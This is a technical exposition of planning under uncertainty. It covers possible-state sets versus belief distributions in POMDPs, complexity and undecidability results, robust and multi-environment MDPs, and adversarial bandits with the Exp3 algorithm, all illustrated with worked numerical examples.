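Leaving out the probabilities can matter when the robot decides whether to recharge now or move once more first. As before, plugging in directly is free in cell 5, using the extension cable costs 1 in cell 4, and any other attempt to recharge costs 10. With an unreliable wall sensor, both choices have the same worst-case cost, so a robot that considers only the worst case has no reason to prefer either. With the probabilities, recharging now with the cable costs $\tfrac34 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 10 = 3.25$ on average. Moving takes the robot to cell 5 with probability 7/8, so the robot should move first, because plugging in directly afterward costs only 1.25 on average even if the sensor never works again.

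Noisy sensors cause a bigger loss. In the tiger problem, a standard test case for POMDPs, an agent has to open one of two doors, and a tiger is behind one of them. The agent can listen first. Suppose each reading correctly indicates the tiger's door 80% of the time, independently of the others. If the doors start out equally likely, five readings of "left" make the left door $4^5 = 1024$ times as likely as the right one to hide the tiger. But every reading is possible wherever the tiger is, so the possible-state set still contains both doors, however many times the agent listens. Observations can only remove states from the set, not make one state more credible than another, so a worst-case agent has no reason to listen.

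The modeller can recover some of this evidence by assuming a limit on the errors, such as at most two wrong readings out of the five. Under that assumption, the majority is always right and the set shrinks to one door. However, with 80% accuracy, three or more of the five readings are wrong about 6% of the time, and the agent would then be certain of the wrong door. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the sensor so that listening occasionally produces a signal that can occur only if the tiger is on a particular side. The set shrinks as soon as that signal arrives, and the agent needs no probabilities to interpret it.

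### Finitely many sets

In return for this loss, the planning problem becomes finite. Five cells have 31 nonempty subsets but infinitely many belief distributions. In the tiger problem, each further "left" observation gives the agent a new distribution but leaves its set unchanged.

The number of sets of states is finite but can be very large. Planning problems usually describe states by variables rather than listing them, and ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 states and $2^{1024}$ sets of states, a number with 309 digits. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) establishes how hard it is to determine whether a plan exists when the problem is described by variables and may have several starting states.

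| What the agent sees | Each action has one outcome | Actions may have several outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Part of the state | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

These complexity classes are listed from smallest to largest. PSPACE problems need memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the description, EXP problems need at most exponential time, EXPSPACE problems at most exponential memory, and 2-EXP problems at most doubly exponential time, such as $2^{2^n}$ steps. Each planning problem in the table is among the hardest in its class. If the agent knows its starting state, every entry in the first column becomes PSPACE, because the agent can predict everything that follows.

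Planning is harder when actions have several possible outcomes, because the plan must branch, and when the state is hidden, because the planner must work with sets of states. To show how much difficulty a hidden state adds, Rintanen constructs planning problems in which a successful plan has to carry out a computation that uses an exponentially large memory. The problem's variables record only one memory cell, and the agent doesn't know which one. A plan that gets any cell wrong fails in the case where that cell is the recorded one, so a plan that works in every case must get every cell right.

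The agent may also need a lot of memory to act, as an example in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) shows. An agent enters one of several loops without knowing which. The numbers of states in the loops are successive primes, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. Each loop has its own action, which is fatal in that loop's last state and harmless elsewhere. There is also an exit action, which is safe only in a last state. At each step, the agent may return to the start, and it sees when this happens. As long as some loop would not be at its last state, that loop's action is safe whichever loop the agent is in. When all the loops would be at their last states together, only the exit is safe. With four loops, this happens after 210 steps. With ten loops, there are only 129 loop states, but the agent has to be able to count to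 about 6.5 billion. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that no policy with less memory can avoid failure, even if it randomises.

### Why no algorithm can handle every success threshold

A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that it is undecidable whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold, even when the agent sees nothing and its plan is just a list of actions. As Rintanen notes, this holds for every fixed threshold strictly between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 1, the problem is one of those in the table above.

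The proof works because a single probability can store a string of any length. *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) gives a short version. A machine reads binary digits and tosses a fair coin for each one. It stops at the first head, succeeding if the current digit is 1 and failing if it is 0. If it never gets a head, it fails. The first digit therefore decides the result with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. For the string 1101, the success probability is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} = \tfrac{13}{16}$, or 0.1101 in binary.

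The argument next uses *Post's correspondence problem*, which is undecidable. The input is a list of pairs of strings, and the problem is to decide whether some sequence of these pairs, with repeats allowed, spells the same string on both sides. For example, the list $A = (1, 11)$, $B = (101, 01)$ has a solution, because $A$ followed by $B$ gives 1101 on both sides.

To turn such a list into a planning problem, make each pair an action. A hidden coin toss at the start decides whether the machine reads the left strings or the right ones, and if it reads the right ones, success and failure are swapped. If $\ell$ and $r$ are the two strings read as binary numbers, the plan succeeds with probability

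$$p = \tfrac12 \ell + \tfrac12 (1 - r),$$

which is exactly 1/2 when $\ell = r$. (The strings have to end in 1, because 0.1 and 0.10 are the same number.) Now run two independent copies and require the first to succeed and the second to fail. This happens with probability $p(1-p)$, which is 1/4 if $p = 1/2$ and less otherwise. The plan $A$ alone gives $p = 3/8$ and a success probability of 15/64, just short of 16/64. The plan $A$, $B$ gives exactly 1/4. An algorithm that could always determine whether some nonempty plan succeeds with probability at least 1/4 would therefore solve Post's problem, which is impossible.

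The difficulty extends beyond plans that land exactly on the threshold. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, presents a proof by Condon and Lipton in which either some plan succeeds with a probability of more than 0.99 or every plan succeeds with a probability of at most 0.01. No algorithm can always tell which, so none can reliably give even a rough estimate of the best success probability. In these problems the agent has to write out the run of a computer program until it stops, and the environment checks the run by tossing coins. A check almost always ends without a verdict, so the agent has to submit the same run many times. Rote estimates that a run of $m$ steps needs about $5 \cdot 4^{m^2}$ repetitions, or $8 \times 10^{60}$ for a run of ten steps. A planner that hasn't yet found a plan that works can never rule out that a longer one would.

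Even small problems can be undecidable. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, constructs a single seven-state environment for which the question is undecidable when only the starting distribution varies. If beliefs are sets of possible states instead of probability distributions, a seven-state environment has at most 127 of them, one for each nonempty subset.

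Expected costs lead to the same trouble, and Rintanen points out that they do so even if the plan must be certain to reach its goal. Limits on the worst-case cost do not, and Rintanen's later paper *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions* explains why. A plan respects a worst-case limit, such as "at most 50 units of energy in any ten steps", if each of its runs does, so the planner can store the recent costs in the state and check every run separately. An expected cost depends on all the runs together and on the probability of each one. With a worst-case limit of this kind, tasks that go on forever are no harder than the ordinary goals in the table.

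### How far the undecidability result reaches

The proofs depend on allowing plans of unlimited length. If the agent has a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many deterministic policies, and randomising can't improve the best expected result, so the planner can in principle compute the best policy. Rintanen cites results by Mundhenk and colleagues for compactly described POMDPs whose horizon may be exponentially long. The problem is complete for EXP when the agent sees the whole state, for NEXP (problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time) when it sees nothing, and for EXPSPACE when it sees part of the state. None of these is higher than the matching entry in the table for sets, so planning with sets is not always easier than planning with probabilities. Its advantage is that the planner can determine whether a plan exists without first fixing a horizon.

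Discounting also makes the problem easier to approximate. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 10 and the discount factor is 0.97. Everything after the first 300 steps then adds less than 0.04 to the total, so a planner can solve a 300-step problem instead. A longer horizon makes the error as small as the designer likes. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) shows that deciding exactly whether the best value meets a threshold is still undecidable, because the two may be too close for any approximation to separate them. But the paper's result about approximation covers only undiscounted objectives.

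Planners can still find good policies for particular POMDPs despite undecidability. *Computational Complexity in Automated Planning and Scheduling* (Rintanen, 2016) lists two practical ways to do this. A planner can search only among policies with limited memory, which may miss a better one, or it can use an algorithm that does not prove its answer optimal. Either is often acceptable to someone who needs a good average result. Undecidability is a more serious problem for someone who needs to know that no acceptable policy exists.

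### When only the possible transitions matter

For some tasks, the exact probabilities don't matter. If an agent has to reach a goal or avoid a failure with probability 1, the planner needs to know only which transitions and observations have a probability above zero, because an outcome with probability 0.001 can ruin the plan just as one with probability 0.9 can. The planner can therefore replace the belief distribution with the possible-state set without losing anything. Chatterjee and colleagues show that both tasks are EXPTIME-complete (EXPTIME is also called EXP) when the states are listed one by one. Both tasks take only polynomial time if the agent sees the state.

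Success with probability 1 is still weaker than certain success, as it was for the robot pressing the lift button. Rintanen gives the example of throwing a die until it shows a six. An agent that can see the die succeeds with probability 1, though only fairness rules out an endless run without a six. An agent that can't see the die has to decide in advance how often to throw. With 26 throws it has a more than 99% chance of at least one six, but no fixed number of throws makes the chance 1. Partial observation can therefore prevent an agent from retrying until it succeeds, because the agent can't tell whether it has succeeded.

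Avoiding failure with probability one is the same as avoiding it in every possible run, because a failure happens after finitely many steps and any finite sequence of possible outcomes has a probability above zero.

The agreement breaks down if the agent only has to get as close to probability 1 as it likes. Fijalkow describes an agent that sees nothing and has two actions, which we can call "check" and "wait". From the start, checking takes it to the left or the right with equal probability. Waiting on the left keeps it there with probability $x$ and otherwise sends it back to the start. Waiting on the right keeps it there with probability $1-x$. A second check succeeds on the left and fails on the right. If the agent checks, waits $n$ times and then repeats this many times over, its chances of success and failure are in a ratio of about

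$$\left(\frac{x}{1-x}\right)^n \text{ to } 1.$$

With $x = 0.6$ and $n = 10$, this ratio is about 58 to 1, and waiting longer raises it without limit. But if $x$ is 0.5 or less, no plan succeeds more than half the time. The possible transitions are the same for every $x$ strictly between 0 and 1, so the set model is the same for an environment where the agent can be almost sure of success and one where it has at best an even chance. Fijalkow shows that it is undecidable in general whether an agent can bring its probability of success arbitrarily close to 1.

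In tasks that never end, the agent may also need to know more than the set of possible states to choose its actions, even when the requirement is to succeed with probability 1. In an example from Rintanen, an agent gets no observations and has to visit state $b$ again and again. One action takes it from $a$ to $b$ and the other from $c$ to $b$. The agent succeeds if it alternates the two actions, but not if it keeps repeating one. Since the set of possible states is always $\{a, b, c\}$, the agent has to remember which action it took last.

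Belly and colleagues give a harder case, in which the agent has to succeed infinitely often and make only finitely many mistakes. Before each attempt it can wait, and sometimes the environment visibly sends it back to the start. After $n$ waits in a row without being sent back, the probability that an attempt would be a mistake is $1/2^n$. If the agent waits for one such step before its first attempt, two before its second, and so on, its expected number of mistakes is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$, so with probability 1 it makes only finitely many. Throughout the waiting, the possible-state set contains both the state in which an attempt would succeed and the one in which it would fail. An agent that relies on the set alone therefore cannot tell whether it has waited one step or a hundred since it was last sent back, and no policy with finite memory achieves the goal.

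Belly and colleagues prove that no general algorithm exists for goals of this kind, even if the agent is sure to learn its exact state again and again. The set is sufficient under the stronger condition that every transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. For any goal in linear temporal logic, a planner can then use the sets to determine whether the agent can achieve it with probability 1. Unlike the usual version, their tiger problem meets this condition because it occasionally gives an unmistakable signal.

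## What if the agent knows a range of probabilities?

If the robot at the river knows a range for the chance $p$ of falling, it can compare the bridge's highest expected cost with the detour's 14. Suppose $p$ lies between 0.0005 and 0.005. The bridge's expected cost, $2 + 998p$, is then at most 6.99, so the robot should cross. If the range is 0.0005 to 0.02, the expected cost could be as high as 21.96, so the robot should take the detour. The lower end of the range doesn't affect either decision, because a smaller chance of falling only lowers the bridge's expected cost.

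A *robust MDP* applies this reasoning to a whole sequence of choices. It has states, actions, costs $c(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, like an ordinary MDP. In place of one transition function it has a set $\mathcal{P}$ of them, and each member $P$ gives a probability distribution over next states for every state and action. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case expected cost:

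$$\min_\pi \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; E_{\pi,P}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr].$$

The most familiar model of this kind is the *interval MDP*, in which the modeller gives a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces robust MDPs back to the 1970s, though they became an active research area only in the mid-2000s.

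### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose nature can choose a distribution from a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ for each state and action, without regard to its choices elsewhere. The worst-case values then satisfy

$$J(s) = \min_a \Bigl[\, c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,J(s') \Bigr].$$

The agent picks an action, nature picks the allowed distribution with the highest expected future cost, and the next state is drawn from that distribution. If $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains a single distribution, the equation is the ordinary one for an MDP. If it contains every distribution over a list $T(s,a)$ of possible next states, the worst expected cost is again the cost of the worst outcome, so the inner maximum becomes $\max_{s' \in T(s,a)} J(s')$. Apart from the discount factor, this gives the equation for planning with sets of outcomes. The set-valued model is therefore the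 robust MDP in which nature may use any distribution over the listed outcomes.

A planner can solve the equation by starting with any guess for $J$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. If the guess is off by at most $\delta$ in every state, then every expected future cost is off by at most $\delta$, and so is the largest of them. Multiplying by $\gamma$ then shrinks the error to at most $\gamma\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a hundred rounds reduce the error to less than 0.003% of its original size.

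In each round, the planner must find the worst distribution in the set, which is easy for simple sets. Suppose an action can lead to three states with future costs of 0, 5 and 20. Their estimated probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each estimate may be off by at most 0.1. The planner moves as much probability as it can from the lowest-cost state to the highest-cost one, which gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected future cost rises from 3.5 to 5.5. With more states, the planner sorts them by cost and keeps shifting probability from the lowest-cost states to the highest-cost ones until it reaches the limits. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for $L_\infty$ sets, in which every probability may differ from its estimate by up to a given amount.

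### Rectangularity

The equation lets nature make a separate choice for every state and action. A set that permits this is *(s,a)-rectangular*, and it has the form

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}(s,a).$$

The name comes from rectangles, in which the range of one coordinate doesn't depend on the value of the other.

In practice, the unknown probabilities in different states are often linked. Suppose a route has two legs, a ford and a ferry, and both depend on the chance $q$ of high water, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The ford has an expected cost of $20q$, because it is dangerous when the water is high, and the ferry has an expected cost of $20(1-q)$, because it gets stuck when the water is low. Without discounting, the whole route has an expected cost of 20 for every $q$. But a planner that works backwards and takes the worst case at each state assumes low water at the ferry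 and high water at the ford, and gets 40. If another route costs 30 for certain, the planner wrongly prefers it. Its calculation is correct only if $q$ can take a different value for each leg.

A weaker condition, *s-rectangularity*, requires nature to choose probabilities separately for each state but lets it link the probabilities for different actions within a state. Suppose a parcel is behind the left door with probability $q$ and behind the right door with probability $1-q$, and the robot may open one of them. Even if $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1, a robot that chooses by tossing a coin finds the parcel half the time. An (s,a)-rectangular version of this problem has separate ranges for the success of "open left" and "open right". Nature can then set both probabilities to zero, as if the parcel were behind neither door, so the robot has no guaranteed chance of finding it. In effect,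 nature sees which door the robot has chosen before deciding where the parcel is.

The agent may therefore need to randomise under s-rectangularity, whereas a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is enough under (s,a)-rectangularity. The best probabilities for choosing actions can be irrational even when every number in the problem is rational. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 1/2, in which the best policy that depends only on the current state takes the first action with probability $\sqrt{3} - 1$, about 0.73.

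Under either condition, nature's problem is also an MDP once the agent's policy is fixed. Nature's actions in each state are the distributions it may choose there, and it chooses them to maximise the agent's cost. An ordinary MDP is tractable because a policy can combine any action in one state with any action in another. Rectangularity lets nature combine its choices across states in the same way, so the planner can also find nature's best response by dynamic programming. Grand-Clément argues that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest condition that makes this possible.

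### Why general sets are hard

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a single policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément shows this with a problem in which the agent has nothing to decide, adapting a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues. (This example and the next use rewards, so nature now tries to keep the agent's total low.)

Suppose a vehicle moves among $n$ towns along one-way roads. It starts in its home town, and the agent earns 1 for every step the vehicle spends there. Nature sets the probability of taking each road. As usual, the probabilities of the roads out of each town must add up to 1, but here the probabilities of the roads into each town must also add up to 1. This second requirement links nature's choices in different towns, so the set is not rectangular.

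Nature wants the vehicle to stay away from home for as long as possible. The requirement on incoming roads means that the vehicle returns after at most $n$ steps on average. For a given average, any variation in the return time raises the expected discounted reward, because early returns gain more than late ones lose. Nature therefore does best if the vehicle always returns after exactly $n$ steps, which is possible only if the roads allow a tour that visits every town once before coming home. If such a tour exists, the lowest reward is

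$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^n},$$

or about 2.44 for five towns and $\gamma = 0.9$. Otherwise it is higher. Anyone who could always compute the worst case quickly could therefore determine quickly whether a map has such a tour.

That is the *Hamiltonian cycle problem*, which is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. It is hard even though nature's choices here form a convex set with a short list of linear constraints. Without the requirement on incoming roads, nature could choose each town's outgoing roads separately, and the worst case would be easy to compute.

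### Does nature choose once or at every step?

A range of probabilities can mean that the probability is fixed but unknown, or that it may change from step to step. The bridge may have a constant chance of failing that nobody has measured, or a chance that varies with the weather. In the first case, an agent that repeats the task can learn from experience.

Grand-Clément illustrates the difference with an example that has a starting state, a good state and a bad state. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability $p$ and to the bad state otherwise. Action 2 reverses these probabilities. The agent earns 1 in the good state and nothing elsewhere, and it returns to the start after each visit to the good or bad state. Since $p$ can only be 0 or 1, one action always leads to the good state and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which.

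A *stationary* policy uses the same rule every time it visits a state. The best one tosses a coin at the start each time, which guarantees

$$\frac12 \cdot \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 2.37 \quad \text{for } \gamma = 0.9.$$

If nature has fixed $p$ once and for all, the agent can do better by tossing a coin only on its first visit. It repeats the action if it reached the good state and switches to the other one if it didn't. From then on it always succeeds, so it guarantees

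$$\gamma\left(\frac12 + \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right) \approx 4.29.$$

If nature can choose $p$ again before every visit, this second policy is bad. Nature can change $p$ after the first visit and leave it there, and the agent then fails every time.

| Policy | $p$ is 0 or 1, fixed once | $p$ is 0 or 1, chosen anew each time | $p$ is anywhere from 0 to 1, fixed once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin every time | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
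| Toss once, then learn from the result | 4.29 | 0.45 | 2.37 |

In the last column, the set also contains every value between its two members. Nature can then set $p$ to 1/2, which makes the two actions equally good and leaves the agent nothing useful to learn.

More generally, when the sets are convex and s-rectangular, a stationary policy gives the best guarantee, and that guarantee is the same whether or not nature commits. Against a stationary policy, nature faces an ordinary MDP, so it loses nothing by making the same choice whenever it returns to a state. The best stationary policy therefore guarantees the same amount against a fixed nature and a changing one. No other policy guarantees more against a fixed nature, so none can guarantee more against a changing nature, which has more options. Researchers can therefore often use the same algorithm for both interpretations. The proof for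 (s,a)-rectangular sets is similar and doesn't need convexity.

Two policies with the same guarantee can still differ in how well they perform. Suppose $p$ can be anywhere from 0 to 1 but never changes. After the first visit, the learning agent succeeds with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 1/2 if $p = 1/2$ and higher for every other value. At $p = 0.9$ it earns about 3.60 on average, while the agent that always tosses a coin still earns 2.37. The learning policy dominates the coin-tossing one, but a planner that compares only worst cases ranks them equally.

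### A game between the agent and nature

If nature chooses at every step, it and the agent are playing a *stochastic game*, in which two players with opposite interests make moves and chance also affects the next state. With (s,a)-rectangular sets, the agent chooses an action first, and nature then chooses a distribution. With s-rectangular sets, they choose at the same time, as in the example with the parcel and the doors.

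The correspondence is useful because researchers have studied stochastic games since the 1950s, but turning a robust MDP into a game with finitely many moves can take a lot of computation. Nature only needs to choose among the corners of its set, since an expected cost is linear in the probabilities and so reaches its maximum at a corner, but there can be a great many corners. Suppose an action has 20 possible next states, each with an estimated probability of 0.05 that may be off by up to 0.01. At a corner, ten of the probabilities are at their upper limit and ten at their lower limit, which gives 184,756 corners for a single action. Asadi and colleagues point out that a 2021 claim of a polynomial-time algorithm for $L_\infty$ sets did not account for how quickly the number of corners grows.

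### How quickly can a planner solve a robust MDP?

Several papers from 2026 fill this gap by analysing *robust policy iteration*, which finds the worst-case value of the current policy, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until nothing improves. Asadi and colleagues prove that for (s,a)-rectangular $L_\infty$ sets and a fixed discount factor, the algorithm is *strongly polynomial*. Its number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of states and actions, not on how many digits the probabilities have.

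Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, allow any convex set that linear inequalities describe. For a given deterministic policy under (s,a)-rectangularity, the planner can look for the largest values $v(s)$ that satisfy

$$v(s) \le r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\,v(s') \quad \text{for every allowed } p.$$

There are infinitely many distributions $p$ and hence infinitely many constraints. Linear programming duality, a standard technique, replaces them with a short list, so a computer can evaluate the policy in polynomial time. Deciding whether some policy achieves a given value is therefore in NP, because a computer can check a proposed policy by evaluating it.

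For s-rectangular sets, Suilen and Pérez prove only that the question is in PSPACE. They write it as a logical statement about real numbers: there exist a randomised policy and a list of values that satisfy certain inequalities for every distribution nature may choose. Computers can decide statements of this form using polynomial memory.

| Nature's choices | Fixed discount factor | Discount factor is part of the input |
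|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular, linear constraints | polynomial time | in NP, at least as hard as parity games |
| s-rectangular, linear constraints | in PSPACE | in PSPACE, at least as hard as parity games |
| not rectangular | evaluating a policy can be NP-hard | evaluating a policy can be NP-hard |

As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the limit on the number of rounds grows slightly faster than $1/(1-\gamma)$. For 100 states with two actions each, the limit that Suilen and Pérez prove is about 1.2 million rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 161 million at $\gamma = 0.999$. Each extra 9 in $\gamma$ adds one digit to the input but makes the limit more than ten times as large, so the limit grows exponentially with the length of the input.

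Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, extend the strongly polynomial results to all interval MDPs and to several sets based on distances between distributions. They also show how to write an (s,a)-rectangular problem with a fixed discount factor as one linear program, by encoding enough rounds of policy iteration as linear constraints. Conversely, any linear program can be turned into a robust MDP, so a strongly polynomial algorithm for this whole class would give one for linear programming, which was a famous open problem when they wrote. OpenAI has since solved that problem, as Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* With Zhong and Ye's construction, a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming also gives one for the whole class of robust MDPs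 at a fixed discount factor.

### The parity-game question

In a *parity game*, two players move a token around a graph forever. Each position has a number, and the winner depends on whether the highest number that keeps coming up is even or odd. Suilen and Pérez connect these games to robust MDPs through the set-valued model. They start with a game in which the agent collects discounted rewards and an opponent picks the next state from a list after each of the agent's actions. This game is a robust MDP in which nature may use any distribution over the list. Parity games can be translated into such discounted games, so a polynomial-time algorithm for robust MDPs with the discount factor as part of the input would also solve parity games in polynomial time. Suilen and Pérez say that whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question.

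*Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, 2025) had already presented an algorithm for parity games with a running time of order $n^2(n+m)$, where $n$ is the number of positions and $m$ the number of possible moves. But in October 2026, Zhong and Ye still called it an open problem whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time. That month, *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) also called it a major open question whether the more general discounted games can be. The paper proves that a version of policy iteration takes polynomial time on average after small random changes to a game, which helps explain why the method is so fast in practice.

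Other results that month gave *quasipolynomial* algorithms for a wider range of games. The running times of these algorithms grow faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Parity games have had such algorithms since 2017. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists new ones for mean-payoff games, in which the players compete over the average reward per step, and for stochastic games. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, independently found a method that works for every update that shrinks the largest error, including the robust Bellman update, and does not depend on the rules of any particular game.

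Their algorithm keeps a box that contains the solution, with one dimension for each unknown value. In each round, it moves one of the two faces in every dimension inwards by an eighth of the box's width. The hard part is determining which face can move without cutting off the solution. The algorithm gets a weak hint about this by solving two problems of half the size, then combines many such hints by majority vote. For robust MDPs with (s,a)-rectangular linear constraints, it approximates the values in quasipolynomial time even when the discount factor is extremely close to 1.

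*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (November 2026) addresses games in which chance decides the next move at only a fixed number of positions. If its polynomial bound covers games with no such positions, it also settles whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time, because they can be translated into mean-payoff games without chance. That still wouldn't guarantee a polynomial-time algorithm for robust MDPs when the discount factor is part of the input. Parity games can be translated into robust MDPs, so a fast algorithm for parity games would only remove one reason to think that robust MDPs are hard.

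### When the state is hidden too

A *robust POMDP* is a POMDP whose transition or observation probabilities are known only to lie in given sets. Even if these sets are convex and rectangular, it can matter whether nature commits, because the agent's policy may depend on things the hidden state doesn't record, such as how much time has passed.

Consider a machine that works today. Each night it keeps working with some probability $u$ between 1/2 and 1, and once broken it stays broken. A robot can't see the machine but has to guess its condition on each of the next two days, and it earns 1 for each correct guess. The robot doesn't learn the result of its first guess before making the second.

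If $u$ is the same on both nights, the machine works on the first day with probability $u$ and on the second with probability $u^2$. The robot can guess "working" on the first day, and on the second day guess "working" with probability 1/6 and "broken" otherwise. Its expected reward is

$$u + \tfrac16 u^2 + \tfrac56(1-u^2),$$

which is lowest at $u = 1/2$ and $u = 1$, where it is 7/6. No policy can guarantee more.

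If nature can choose $u$ separately for each night, it can pick 1/2 for the first and 1 for the second. The machine then works with probability 1/2 on both days, and every policy earns 1 on average. A robot that could see the machine would earn 2 in either case.

A robust POMDP must therefore specify when nature chooses and what it knows then. Suppose the robot computes that the probability that the machine works is between 1/2 and 1 on the first day and between 1/4 and 1 on the second. Both ranges contain 1/2, but no single $u$ makes the probability 1/2 on both days. If the robot treats the two ranges separately, it is planning against a nature that can change $u$, even if the modeller didn't intend that.

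### A list of possible environments

Sometimes the agent has a short list of complete models, perhaps because two experts disagree. A *multi-environment POMDP* is a finite list of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different probabilities. Nature picks one at the start and never changes it, and the agent looks for a policy that does well whichever one nature picks. If the agent can see the state in every environment, the result is a multi-environment MDP. Grand-Clément's example with $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ is a multi-environment MDP.

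A planner can combine the list into a single POMDP by adding the name of the environment to the hidden state. With 5 environments of 20 states each, the new model has 100 states. All its probabilities are known except the starting distribution, because nature decides how likely each environment is. Let $v_i(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $i$. If nature gives the environments weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, the best policy for those weights earns

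$$V(w) = \max_\pi \sum_i w_i\, v_i(\pi).$$

For a task with a fixed number of steps, the best guarantee a randomised policy can give equals the lowest value of $V(w)$ over all possible weights. The planner can therefore search for the weights that minimise $V(w)$, solving an ordinary POMDP for each set of weights it tries. The search is easier because $V$ is convex, but each POMDP may still take a long time to solve. With no limit on the number of steps, the undecidability results for POMDPs apply here too, since an ordinary POMDP is the case where the list has one entry.

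In the tiger problem, suppose one engineer says that the sensor identifies the tiger's door correctly 80% of the time. Another suspects that somebody has swapped its wires, which would make it correct only 20% of the time. The agent can list both probabilities and choose the strategy with the best guarantee. It gets one reading and then opens a door. Trusting the reading guarantees only a 20% chance of avoiding the tiger, and so does doing the opposite. The best the agent can guarantee is 50%, by ignoring the sensor and picking a door at random.

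Now suppose the agent can first test the sensor once in a place where it already knows the answer. It trusts the later reading if the test was correct and reverses it if the test was wrong. It then avoids the tiger with probability $0.8 \cdot 0.8 + 0.2 \cdot 0.2 = 0.68$, whether the wiring is normal or swapped. This policy is also best for an agent that assigns the swapped wiring any probability from 0.2 to 0.8. With three tests and a majority vote, the guarantee rises to about 0.74, and with many tests it approaches 0.8. If somebody could swap the wires again before each reading, the tests would be useless and the guarantee would fall back to 0.5.

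## How can an agent learn when the environment follows no fixed distribution?

Testing the tiger sensor helped only because its wiring could not change between readings. Even when everything can change from one round to the next, an agent can still learn to do nearly as well as a modest benchmark, such as the best single action in hindsight.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, study the simplest case. An agent has $K$ actions and $T$ rounds. In each round, nature assigns every action a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent picks one action and sees only that action's reward. Their example is sending data packets along one of several routes through a network, where no simple statistical model may fit the delays. If $x_i(t)$ is the reward of action $i$ in round $t$ and $i_t$ is the agent's choice, the cumulative regret is

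$$R_T = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^T x_i(t) - \sum_{t=1}^T x_{i_t}(t).$$

The agent learns if its regret is *sublinear*, meaning it grows more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Suppose a coin flip before each round decides which of two doors has a parcel behind it. No agent can expect to find more than half of the parcels, so none can match someone who knows every flip. But always opening the same door also finds only about half, so the agent has little regret compared with the best single door. One door can be much better than the other only if parcels are behind it much more often, and the agent can notice that.

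### The Exp3 algorithm

The agent has to randomise. If it follows a deterministic rule, nature can predict its choice and put the parcel behind the other door every time. After 10,000 rounds the agent has found nothing, even though one of the doors has had at least 5,000 parcels behind it. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) makes the same point about adversarial rewards in general.

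Auer and colleagues' algorithm is Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It keeps a weight $w_i$ for each action. All weights start at 1, and each round has four steps:

1. Compute a probability for each action, using a small constant $\eta$:
$$p_i = (1-\eta)\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\eta}{K}.$$
2. Draw an action from these probabilities and receive its reward.
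3. Estimate the reward of every action. The estimate $\hat{x}_i$ is $x_i/p_i$ for the action taken and 0 for the others.
4. Multiply each weight $w_i$ by $\exp(\eta\,\hat{x}_i/K)$.

The term $\eta/K$ keeps every probability above zero. Without it, the agent might stop choosing an action that gives low rewards at first, and so miss large rewards later.

Dividing by $p_i$ makes the estimates correct on average, because $p_i \cdot x_i/p_i + (1-p_i)\cdot 0 = x_i$. If the agent takes an action that had probability 0.1 and receives a reward of 1, it records an estimate of 10, which makes up for the rounds in which it took another action and recorded a 0.

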